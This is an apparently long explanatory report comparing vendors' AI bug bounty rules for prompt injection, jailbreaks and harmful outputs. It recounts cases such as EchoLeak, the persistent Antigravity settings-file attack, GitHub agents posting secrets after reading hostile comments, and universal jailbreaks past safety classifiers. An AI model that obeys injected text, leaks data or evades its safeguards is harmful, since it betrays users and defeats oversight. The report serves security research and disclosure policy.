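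The order in which a tool ranks its instructions can itself be a problem. The AI security company Mindgard examined the code of Antigravity, a programming tool that Google released in November 2025, and found six levels of instructions. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), rules stored inside a project ranked above the messages the user typed. If a developer downloaded a stranger's project, Antigravity therefore gave the stranger's rules more weight than the developer's own requests.

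Vendors also put filters in front of models, but attacks are hard to tell from harmless text. When Google (2026) searched web pages for typical injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of a million emails, it would stop 95 attacks, miss five, and block about 10,000 harmless messages. A stricter filter would block even more harmless messages.

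A model may also refuse to carry out an injected command. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to download and run a stranger's program inside Antigravity, but he got past both models' refusals. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he calls such refusals suggestions and "not a security boundary".

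Limiting what a fooled model can do is more reliable. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) lists three things data theft needs: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send the data out. If engineers remove any one of these, the theft fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. An email assistant can do without loading images from unknown websites, which is one way to send data out, but it would be nearly useless if it couldn't read emails from strangers. Blocking the way out also doesn't stop an injection that deletes files. Vendors can therefore fix particular injection flaws but have no complete fix for prompt injection.

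### One instruction in three settings

When an instruction tells a model to drop its current task and do something else, vendors' rules for it depend heavily on who wrote it and what the model does next.

| Setting | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types it into their own chat | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A web page hides it, and a summary comes out false | Probably out of scope | Content-related issue, no bounty | Probably out of scope |
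| An email hides it, and an agent sends away the victim's data with no click | In scope | Critical | In scope if it works at least half the time |

In the first case, the user might get a customer service chatbot to write a poem that nobody else sees. This usually earns no reward unless the reply exposes something valuable, such as OpenAI's confidential information about how its models reason, and then the reward is for exposing that information rather than for the injection.

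In the second case, a used car dealer might hide text on a web page so that a browser assistant tells shoppers the dealer gives full refunds, although the visible page says it gives none. The shopper is a real victim and may lose money. Google's 2023 exclusion covered misleading content in "your own session", which doesn't describe a shopper whom somebody else deceived. But the false answer doesn't change the shopper's account or leak any data, so the attack fits poorly into the categories of Google's October 2025 program. It would fit better if the hidden text planted a false note in the assistant's memory and the assistant repeated it in later chats. SecurityWeek lists persistent manipulation of a victim's "AI environment" among the flaws Google covers.

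Microsoft would treat the false summary as a content-related issue. Its classification lists false content meant to deceive people among the problems the company may investigate. Researchers can report such content through the same portal as security flaws by choosing "AI derived harm", but Microsoft excludes these reports from Copilot bounties. OpenAI might consider the report individually if the researcher could show a direct path to harm and a specific fix.

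The third case resembles one of Google's examples. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's list of qualifying flaws includes an injection that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and another that makes Google Home unlock a door.

Microsoft would rate the same theft critical, but it pays a Copilot bounty only if the program covers the affected product. The program's April 2026 version covered the consumer assistant in browsers, phone apps, Windows, WhatsApp and Telegram, when tested with a personal account. It did not list Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads companies' emails and documents. A flaw there could still earn money under Microsoft's standard award policy, but a researcher would do well to check which program applies before doing weeks of work.

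### What OpenAI's safety program covers

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, the second program it opened in March 2026, has the most detailed public rules on hijacked agents of the three.

| Area | What qualifies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party prompt injection | An outsider's text takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information | Reproducible at least 50% of the time |
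| Forbidden actions on OpenAI's website | One of OpenAI's agents performs them | At scale |
| Other harmful agent actions | One of OpenAI's agents does something potentially harmful that the rows above don't cover | Plausible and material harm |
| Proprietary information | A model's reply reveals such information about reasoning, or another flaw exposes OpenAI's secrets | None stated in the announcement |
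| Accounts and platform | A way around bans, controls on automation or checks on an account's trustworthiness | Unauthorized access to features or data belongs in the security program |
| Anything else | A flaw with a direct path to user harm | A specific fix exists; OpenAI decides case by case |

The program runs on Bugcrowd. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it covers agents such as the Atlas browser, the programming tool Codex, and Operator, which carries out tasks on websites. It also covers connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, and flaws in the use of Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI assistants to outside tools. Researchers who test MCP connections must follow other companies' terms as well as OpenAI's. For example, a researcher who plants a test instruction in another company's ticketing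 system may need that company's permission, even though the target is ChatGPT.

OpenAI doesn't define "plausible and material harm" in its announcement. A natural reading is that the attack must be realistic and the damage must matter to someone. An agent that cancels a user's flight after reading a hostile web page would meet both conditions. An agent that adds an odd greeting to a draft email wouldn't cause material harm. If an agent empties a bank account only after the user pastes in a page of the attacker's instructions, the harm might not be plausible.

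OpenAI's safety and security teams both review reports and can move them between the two programs, so a researcher who reports a prompt injection shouldn't have to guess whether a hijacked agent is a security flaw or a safety problem. The highest rewards go to reports of serious, "consistently reproducible" flaws that include clear recommendations for a fix. A researcher who can't fix the model can still recommend a change to the product, such as making the agent ask the user before it emails a new address.

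### Does the 50% rule make sense?

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also shows how often an unreliable attack gets through. If an attack works 8% of the time and the attacker makes 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.015 ≈ 98%

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 8% | 8% | 57% | 98% |
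| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

An attacker can send fifty emails for almost nothing, so even an attack that usually fails can be almost certain to rob someone by the end of the day. OpenAI could refuse a report about such an attack under the 50% rule.

The calculation assumes the tries are independent, which they might not be. For example, the attack might work every time for the 8% of users who have a certain setting turned on and never for anyone else. Sending 50 emails to one random user would then succeed only 8% of the time. But sending one email each to 50 random users would still have a 98% chance of reaching at least one vulnerable user, so the assumption matters much less if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is.

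A real injection may work on some attempts and fail on others. The security company Tenable found that GitHub's Copilot Chat could follow instructions in a file's name. In *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Tenable reports that this didn't work on every attempt, partly because of the model's randomness, but still rates the flaw "medium".

The 50% rule is also hard to apply because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. Suppose a triager tries an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 60% would fail this test about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts, each error would happen less than 3% of the time. Researchers whose attacks are near the threshold therefore have good reason to record many attempts.

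The best argument for a high threshold is that it makes repairs easier to check. Repairs to models often reduce an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. To show reliably that a repair has halved the rate from 8% to 4%, engineers would need about 550 tries before the repair and 550 after it, by the usual statistical standards. To show a drop from 50% to 25%, they would need about 55 before and 55 after. A repair that stops an attack completely is quick to check even when the original rate was low. If the attack used to succeed 8% of the time, 36 failures in a row are good evidence that something has changed, and a script can run 36 tries in minutes.

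That is a real burden, but OpenAI can run a thousand automated tries for an attack that steals people's email. A better rule would also consider how many chances an attacker gets. An injection that arrives by email can fail dozens of times without anyone noticing, but one that requires the victim to open an unusual file may get only one chance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't make this distinction, though the Effective Altruism Forum post discussed earlier quotes an exception in the program's rules for some high-impact attacks that work only part of the time.

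### What happened to real reports

#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An outside attacker could send an employee one email with hidden instructions. When the employee later used Copilot, it could read that email along with the company's internal files and pass some of the files' contents to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything or even open the email.

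*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defenses that Microsoft had in place: a classifier that checked for injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that stopped the page from loading material from unapproved sites. The attackers' email had to get past the classifier without being flagged as an injection, and the stolen data then had to leave by a route that the other two defenses didn't block.

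Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected app, but this failed, partly because the AI was unpredictable. It had a fix ready in April, but found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, thought Microsoft was very slow, although Google took about as long to fix the YouTube leak. Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the flaw came from a basic design problem that could also affect other companies' agents.

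Microsoft clearly accepted EchoLeak as a vulnerability, but it's unclear whether it paid Aim a bounty.

#### Three flaws found by Varonis

Later reports about Copilot support Gruss's view. Researchers at Varonis reported an attack called Reprompt, which could steal data from the consumer version of Copilot after a user clicked one link. According to Red Hot Cyber, they told Microsoft on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft released a fix 135 days later, on January 13, 2026.

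In June 2026 Varonis published another attack, SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated critical and catalogued as CVE-2026-42824. It combined three flaws, none of which was very worrying alone, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner*. A researcher who reported only one of them might well have received no reward.

In August 2026, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a crafted link that could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt without the user's consent, take data from connected apps and plant false entries in its memory.

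#### Three vendors that paid

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack that worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Programmers use these agents to automate code review and other chores on GitHub, a site for sharing software projects.

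On many GitHub projects, anyone can propose a change or leave a comment. The AI agents read this text while they had access to the project's passwords for other services. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that an attacker's comment could make the agents post those passwords on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to collect them. The attacker could then use them to run up bills or tamper with the project's software.

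All three vendors paid bounties, according to Claw Times, which cites reporting by The Register. Their rules would suggest this outcome, because a stranger wrote the text, the project's owner was the victim, and the secrets were real. However, none of the vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number. Security teams use CVE numbers to find out which of their software needs an update, so some users with older versions may not have known they were at risk.

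#### Four reports that Microsoft refused

John Russell's reports, which led to a dispute in January 2026, had the opposite outcome. Besides the file upload trick described earlier, he reported ways to make Copilot reveal its system prompt and run commands in its sandbox, an isolated area meant to keep programs away from anything important. Microsoft closed the cases because the reports "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion.

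Russell tried the same methods on Claude, which refused them all. The comparison is a fair criticism of Copilot, but it doesn't show that Copilot's weakness harmed anyone else. Microsoft's rules expressly exclude leaks of the system prompt, and a user who runs commands in their own sandbox hasn't reached anybody's data. The result would probably have been different if Russell had used the sandbox to reach another customer's files. TecnetOne says the disagreement is about whether these are flaws or known limits of language models, but Microsoft could accept that they are flaws and still reasonably decline to pay.

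#### A disputed report on Antigravity

Mindgard's report on Antigravity was a harder case. The company found that a malicious project could make the agent overwrite a global settings file, so that the attacker's code ran every time the user opened Antigravity, even with a different project or none at all. Uninstalling and reinstalling the program didn't remove the code. The user only had to open the malicious project, mark it as trusted and send the agent any message, even "hi".

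| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 | Google releases Antigravity |
| 19 | Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it |
| 21 | Google closes the report as "intended behavior" that it already knows about; Mindgard objects, and Google reopens it |
| 25 | Google broadens its public list of known issues; Mindgard publishes its findings |
| Late on 25 | Google passes the report to the product team and calls the flaw, on first assessment, not severe enough for a reward |

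Google added that its reward panel would still look at the report, but Mindgard's account, last updated on December 8, 2025, doesn't include the panel's decision. In less than a week, Google had given three reasons for not paying: the behavior was intended, it was already known, and it wasn't severe enough. The first two are hard to reconcile with the third, since Google asked its engineers to consider a fix.

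### The exclusions that decide most disputes

#### The user approved the action

Google's program covers leaks of sensitive information "without user approval". That limit makes sense if the approval is real. If an agent shows a user the complete email and its address before sending it, and the user clicks "send", the agent has done what it should. Microsoft's ratings depend on how much the user has to do. A click lowers the rating from critical to important, and an attack that needs extensive or unlikely user actions usually earns nothing.

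User approval is a weaker safeguard if users can't see what they're approving. Rehberger showed that Antigravity followed instructions written in invisible characters, so a developer could read a file and approve its use without seeing the attack. The default settings also let the model decide which terminal commands were safe to run without approval. Antigravity used tools connected through MCP without requesting approval, and in such cases a vendor would have little basis for rejecting a report on the grounds that the user approved the action.

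Google's list of known issues reflects part of this distinction. It excludes injections that run commands when the user has allowed the agent to run them automatically, but Google asks researchers to file a report if automatic running is off. Mindgard's attack worked with it off, because the agent edited a file instead of running a command. The exception was still on the list in March 2026, when *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026) described another possible way around the setting. Antigravity's agent could change a trusted project's settings files without asking, and some of those settings could start a program. The agent in Microsoft's VS Code, on which Antigravity is based, has a protection against this.

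#### The user trusted the folder or plugin

Programmers have long known that opening a stranger's project can be dangerous because building it may run the stranger's code, so VS Code asks users whether they trust a new folder. A vendor can reasonably argue that a user who says yes has accepted the risk, just as someone who installs a program accepts that it will run.

The argument is much weaker for Antigravity. In VS Code, a user who declines to trust a folder can still read and edit its files. Mindgard found that Antigravity's agent never finished loading if the user declined, so nobody could use the main feature without trusting the folder. The warning also mentioned only that data might be stolen or lost, not that a stranger's code could run on the user's computer from then on.

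Even a sensible decision to trust one folder shouldn't give it power over every other project. An attack that goes well beyond what the user agreed to should count as a flaw, and users' surprise is a useful test of that. I expect most users would be surprised that this attack survived reinstalling the program. The same goes for plugins. Someone who connects a calendar so that an assistant can read appointments hasn't agreed to let a stranger use a meeting invitation to make it search their email. OpenAI's program accepts flaws in connectors that cause material harm, so connecting a service doesn't by itself rule out a reward.

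#### The vendor already knew

Most programs pay only for new findings, and a public list of known issues saves researchers from reporting the same flaw again. For prompt injection, it is hard to decide what the vendor already knew. It is common knowledge that language models can follow hostile text, and if that were enough, no injection would count as new.

Google's Antigravity list originally described data theft only through the preview of formatted text. After Mindgard's report, Google expanded the entry to include theft through "multiple vectors" and "by other means". Mindgard argued that even the new wording didn't cover its attack, which planted lasting code rather than stealing data. It also argued that the attack wasn't a prompt injection, which Google's list excluded, because the agent was following a rules file that Google had designed it to obey. Most people would call it an injection,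 since a stranger's text took control of the agent, but the settings file was a specific weakness that Google could fix.

Known flaws can also remain unfixed for a long time. In May 2025, Rehberger had reported some of Antigravity's flaws to the makers of Windsurf, a programming tool whose code Google later licensed. They were still there when Google released Antigravity six months later. After researchers reported them again, Google listed them publicly and wrote that it was working on fixes. The list helped users, who could change their settings, but researchers could expect no reward for confirming that the flaws affected Google's product.

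Microsoft's exclusion is potentially broader. Its Copilot program lets it refuse any "patterns or categories" of vulnerability for which it is investigating broad mitigations. Microsoft is surely always working on better defenses against prompt injection, so the rule, taken literally, would let it refuse almost every prompt injection report. Its treatment of EchoLeak and SearchLeak suggests that it doesn't read the rule that way, at least when deciding what to fix. Vendors could avoid much of the argument by dating each entry on their lists and judging each report by the list in force when it arrived.

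## Why are most jailbreaks refused, and which ones are paid for?

Only 3 of the 11 policy entries on jailbreaking that Piao and colleagues counted put it in scope. Most vendors wrote their rules with harm to users in mind, which is the kind of harm prompt injection causes. If hidden text makes an email assistant forward a contract, the user has lost something and has good reason to complain. A jailbreak breaks the developer's rules to give users what they asked for. If the user talks the same assistant into writing a fake bank notice, the people at risk are strangers who may receive it later.

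Some attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. For example, a stranger's email could contain text that makes the assistant send threats to the user's colleagues, which it would normally refuse to do. Vendors would probably treat this as a prompt injection, since the user didn't choose to break the assistant's rules.

### Google's case against paying

In its December 2024 review of its first year of AI bounties, Google explained why it excluded jailbreaks. It acknowledged that they have "real, negative effects".

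Google finds the impact of a jailbreak hard to assess because it typically affects only the user's own session. A stolen contract is a loss no matter who took it, but the harm from instructions for making a nerve agent depends on who gets them, and a bored student and a member of an armed group could produce identical transcripts. The triager has to estimate what a stranger might do with the answer and judge whether it is correct, which requires a chemist rather than a security engineer.

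Even after Google retrains a filter to fix one reported jailbreak, it may not be able to tell whether a second report is a duplicate. For example, the new filter might stop the first jailbreak 95% of the time and the second, which is worded differently, 40% of the time.

Sorting jailbreaks by technique doesn't work well either, because people can combine techniques. Ten known techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a program would have to decide whether each combination counts as new. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them in which combining simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. At the other extreme, a vendor could decide that all jailbreaks have the same cause, which is that the model can be persuaded, and pay for only the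 first one reported.

Google's other objection was that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. Anthropic agrees that full protection is probably impossible, but it still pays for some jailbreaks. The number of jailbreaks matters less than how hard they are to find. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the safety research nonprofit that Gleave runs, tried the same attacks on four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. Other attacks might still work on the strongest two, but the results show that imperfect defenses can make a big difference. A report that helps a vendor improve its defenses is therefore useful even if infinitely many jailbreaks remain.

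The research grants Google planned would avoid these problems, but they would only go to people Google had already chosen. Anyone else who finds a serious jailbreak still can't claim a reward. Google was still excluding jailbreaks in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

### The programs that do pay

Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid, or offered to pay, for universal jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects.

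| Program | Dates | Top prize | Needed for the top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: prototype classifiers | 2024 | $15,000 | One jailbreak, ten questions |
| Anthropic: public challenge | February 3–10, 2025 | $20,000 | One jailbreak, eight questions |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic: ongoing program | Version of March 2026 | $35,000 per jailbreak | One new jailbreak, a set of biology questions |
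| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | Testing from July 29, 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt, ten questions |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | Testing from September 16, 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt, ten questions |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | April 23 to July 27, 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | One prompt, five questions |
| OpenAI: ongoing program, starting with GPT-5.6 | From July 9, 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak of a set biology challenge |

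#### Anthropic

Anthropic's bounties test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Under those rules, a model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical weapons. In Anthropic's own tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That average doesn't show whether the remaining successes are isolated or come from one method that gets past the filter on almost any question, so Anthropic used the bounties to look for such a method.

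In 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. The researchers who attacked the prototype classifiers received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. According to Anthropic, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none found a universal jailbreak.

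Unlike the earlier test, the public challenge in February 2025 had winners. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass every level with a single, universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do it with several. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams, one of which had found a universal jailbreak, won a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined. The two tests used different sets of questions, so the results are not directly comparable, but the second result is a reason not to treat thousands of hours without a winner in the first as proof that there was nothing to find.

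Later in 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to test an updated version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, offering up to $25,000. The program has since become permanent. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants sign a confidentiality agreement and receive the questions and free access to Anthropic's most advanced public model and its current classifiers, so new releases enter the program without a new announcement. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

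All of this is separate from Anthropic's ordinary bounty for flaws in its code and infrastructure. The May 7, 2026 version of that program excludes jailbreaks and lists an email address for reporting them.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety program but has run private campaigns on biological risk. Applicants to its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) needed a ChatGPT account and had to submit their track record and a 150-word plan. Those accepted signed a confidentiality agreement. To win, one prompt had to get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers "from a clean chat", meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts.

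OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes but also required that the jailbreak not trigger OpenAI's moderation. This makes sense if triggering moderation leads to a quick ban, because an attacker who loses the account after one answer may never get the other nine.

OpenAI's next campaign, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's programming tool, and cut the list of questions from ten to five. An imperfect jailbreak is much more likely to clear a shorter list. If a prompt has a 90% chance of getting each answer, and the chances are independent, it clears all ten questions with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% and all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. The chances probably aren't independent, since a prompt that fails on one question about growing a pathogen is likely to fail on similar ones, and OpenAI may have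 made the five questions harder.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a permanent private program and doubled the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. OpenAI said it would continue the program with future models and tell participants about changes. An October 29 copy of OpenAI's notice still listed GPT-5.6 as the newest model covered, so the public can't tell whether models released that autumn were added.

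OpenAI's notices for these campaigns don't include participant numbers or results. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had won the old one, or because it wanted to attract better researchers, but it gave no reason. Anthropic published results from its early bounties, which makes them much better evidence of how well its safeguards work.

### What makes these jailbreaks payable

Both companies solved the problem of judging a jailbreak's impact by deciding in advance which answers would be dangerous. If experts have already chosen ten questions that the model should never answer, a triager doesn't have to guess how someone might misuse the jailbreak. The list also makes results easier to reproduce, because staff can run the researcher's prompt on the same questions.

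A program needs to check whether an answer is accurate as well as whether the model refused, because a model may write three convincing pages about a pathogen that are wrong in every step that matters. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and decides at its "sole discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough. This lets it reject worthless answers, but it also means the company judges whether someone has broken its own safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to play down successful attacks, since they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They want developers to publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. But a complete rubric for biological weapons could help an attacker, so developers would have to leave some details out.

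The named safeguard gives engineers a limited target to repair and a way to measure whether a change helped, though this doesn't refute Google's point about infinite jailbreaks. Retraining a whole model to refuse a new kind of request is slow and can change its behaviour elsewhere, while a separate classifier is smaller and has one job.

OpenAI avoided the duplicate problem in its first three campaigns by paying the full prize only to the first winner. It had promised nothing for a second universal jailbreak, so it didn't have to decide whether one was new. Anthropic's current program pays for each "novel" jailbreak, so Anthropic has to judge whether each one is new, and it reserves that decision for itself.

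A fixed period limits spending and lets staff know when they will be busy. It seems to be the least important part of the design, because both companies have now replaced short campaigns with permanent programs. The companies still control costs by choosing who may take part.

Under the all-or-nothing criterion, a prompt that gets answers to nine of the ten questions earns only whatever smaller award OpenAI chooses to give, even if those nine include the most dangerous ones. The companies have a reasonable case for favoring jailbreaks that work on many questions, since building a weapon takes many steps and a method that works on only one leaves the attacker stuck on the rest. But an attacker with some expertise may need help with only one step.

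### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic's bounties had focused mainly on weapons, but the jailbreak with the largest consequences so far concerned hacking. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, outsiders in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts to break its safeguards, over an estimated 1,000 hours. According to SC Media, they found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak.

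Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a minor jailbreak because weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

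The Amazon method was narrow, so a bounty for universal jailbreaks might have paid little or nothing for it, yet the government considered it serious enough to act on within days. Such bounties weren't designed for cases like this, and vendors need some way to rate jailbreaks that aren't universal.

Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, which is evidence against Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that claim, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. "Cannot be patched" is therefore too strong for a jailbreak like this one, but the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a side effect that most software patches don't have. Blocking one technique also doesn't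 show how well the classifier handles the next.

Another argument that month was over whether a researcher had jailbroken Fable 5 at all. The researcher posted what looked like a successful bypass, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders had no agreed standard for checking this.

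### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Graders consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 and graders skip the other three factors.

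One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been severe because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw, so the model could add no further harm.

The draft also allows graders to raise a score if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix. Bounty rules usually do the opposite, since vendors have cited the lack of a fix as a reason not to pay. Both positions make sense if bounties are meant to pay for repairs, but a vendor may then pay the least for the jailbreaks it considers most worrying.

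In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four qualities, which are much like Anthropic's. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework deals with cyberattacks, so it doesn't yet help grade jailbreaks about pathogens.

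Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks alongside its draft scale, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the channel pays nothing. Better ratings may make payment easier but don't guarantee it.

### An outside buyer

0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, buys flaws in other companies' AI products. Like many vendors, it separates prompt injections that make an application read, change or run something without permission from jailbreaks that affect only a model's output, but unlike them, it buys both. Under its *Program Scope*, the prompt injections are "app" violations, worth $1,000 to $15,000, and the jailbreaks go into a separate category for models.

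0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* compares its scoring system for jailbreaks to the CVSS formula for ordinary flaws. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score out of 10 is

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works. Fidelity measures the quality of the forbidden answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95.

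A second jailbreak that gives perfect answers on all three subjects but works on only two models from one vendor scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 6.8, slightly less than the first. The affected vendor would surely consider the second one more urgent. 0DIN's formula suits a buyer interested in the whole industry, and it rewards researchers for testing a method on several companies' models, which no single vendor has much reason to pay for.

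0DIN's formula doesn't count how much the answers add to what an attacker could already find. A method that reliably extracts well-known facts from every model would score 10, while Anthropic's scale would give it zero if those facts were about hacking. 0DIN's score is therefore better at measuring how badly safeguards fail than how much harm the failure could do.

Some of Google's objections don't apply to 0DIN because it is an outsider. It can pay for information about a weakness without having to repair it, so an endless supply of jailbreaks is less of a problem. But it can't change anyone's model, so a researcher who sells it a jailbreak has no guarantee that the vendor will fix the flaw.

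### Do these designs answer the objections?

They largely answer Google's objection about impact, but only for subjects where one good answer from a model could contribute to a disaster. For those subjects, a vendor can reasonably pay before anyone has been harmed. The same method would work for lesser harms. A vendor could write ten requests for scam letters, hire fraud investigators to grade the results, and pay for a prompt that gets all ten past a named filter. But the prize would be hard to justify, because a criminal can already write a convincing letter or use a model with weaker safeguards. Most jailbreaks add similarly little harm, which is a better reason to refuse them than the fact that there are infinitely many.

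The objection about duplicates still applies. OpenAI avoided the problem by offering a single prize, Anthropic relies on its own judgment, and the new severity scales don't measure novelty. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores higher if it is easy to find, and one that is already public gets the full score. A vendor using the scale to set bounties would need a separate rule for novelty. Otherwise, it would offer more for a jailbreak copied from social media than for the same jailbreak if its discoverer had kept it secret.

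## Are harmful outputs and hallucinations rightly left out?

A jailbreak defeats a safeguard, but hallucinations and many harmful outputs happen without an attack. An email assistant might invent a meeting, or rank job applicants lower because of their names, while helping an ordinary user with their inbox. Vendors have good reasons not to pay for every report of such an answer. Those reasons are weaker when one fault affects a whole group of people, and they don't apply when an attacker can use a model's mistake to run code on someone's computer.

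### Where the reports go

Most vendors that refuse content issues still let people report them. Google relies on feedback buttons, and others offer a web form or a safety email address. Brave, the browser maker, doesn't accept "AI misuse" or "issues with models" as vulnerabilities but takes such reports through another channel. These channels pay nothing, and Piao and colleagues don't know who reads the reports. They guess that software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists receive the AI ones, though they call this a provocative simplification.

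OpenAI has one form for reporting content problems and another, on Bugcrowd, for reporting vulnerabilities. In their survey, Longpre and colleagues counted 12 to 15 fields on the content form and seven on the Bugcrowd form. The content form nonetheless collects only eight of the kinds of information they looked for, while the Bugcrowd form collects 11. They also found that reports through Bugcrowd had arrangements for public disclosure and for coordinating with other organizations, but they found none for the content form.

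Microsoft, whose portal calls these reports "AI derived harm", has the most detailed public rules. It lists 11 categories of content it may investigate, including these:

| Category | What the content must do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help with harmful use and contain information that isn't readily available to the public |
| Information integrity | Be false, misleading or incomplete, with intent to deceive |
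| Fairness | Treat people unequally, or serve them worse, because of who they are |
| Inappropriate language | Be offensive, profane or abusive |
| Malicious uses | Greatly reduce the effort or skill needed for harmful or unlawful acts |

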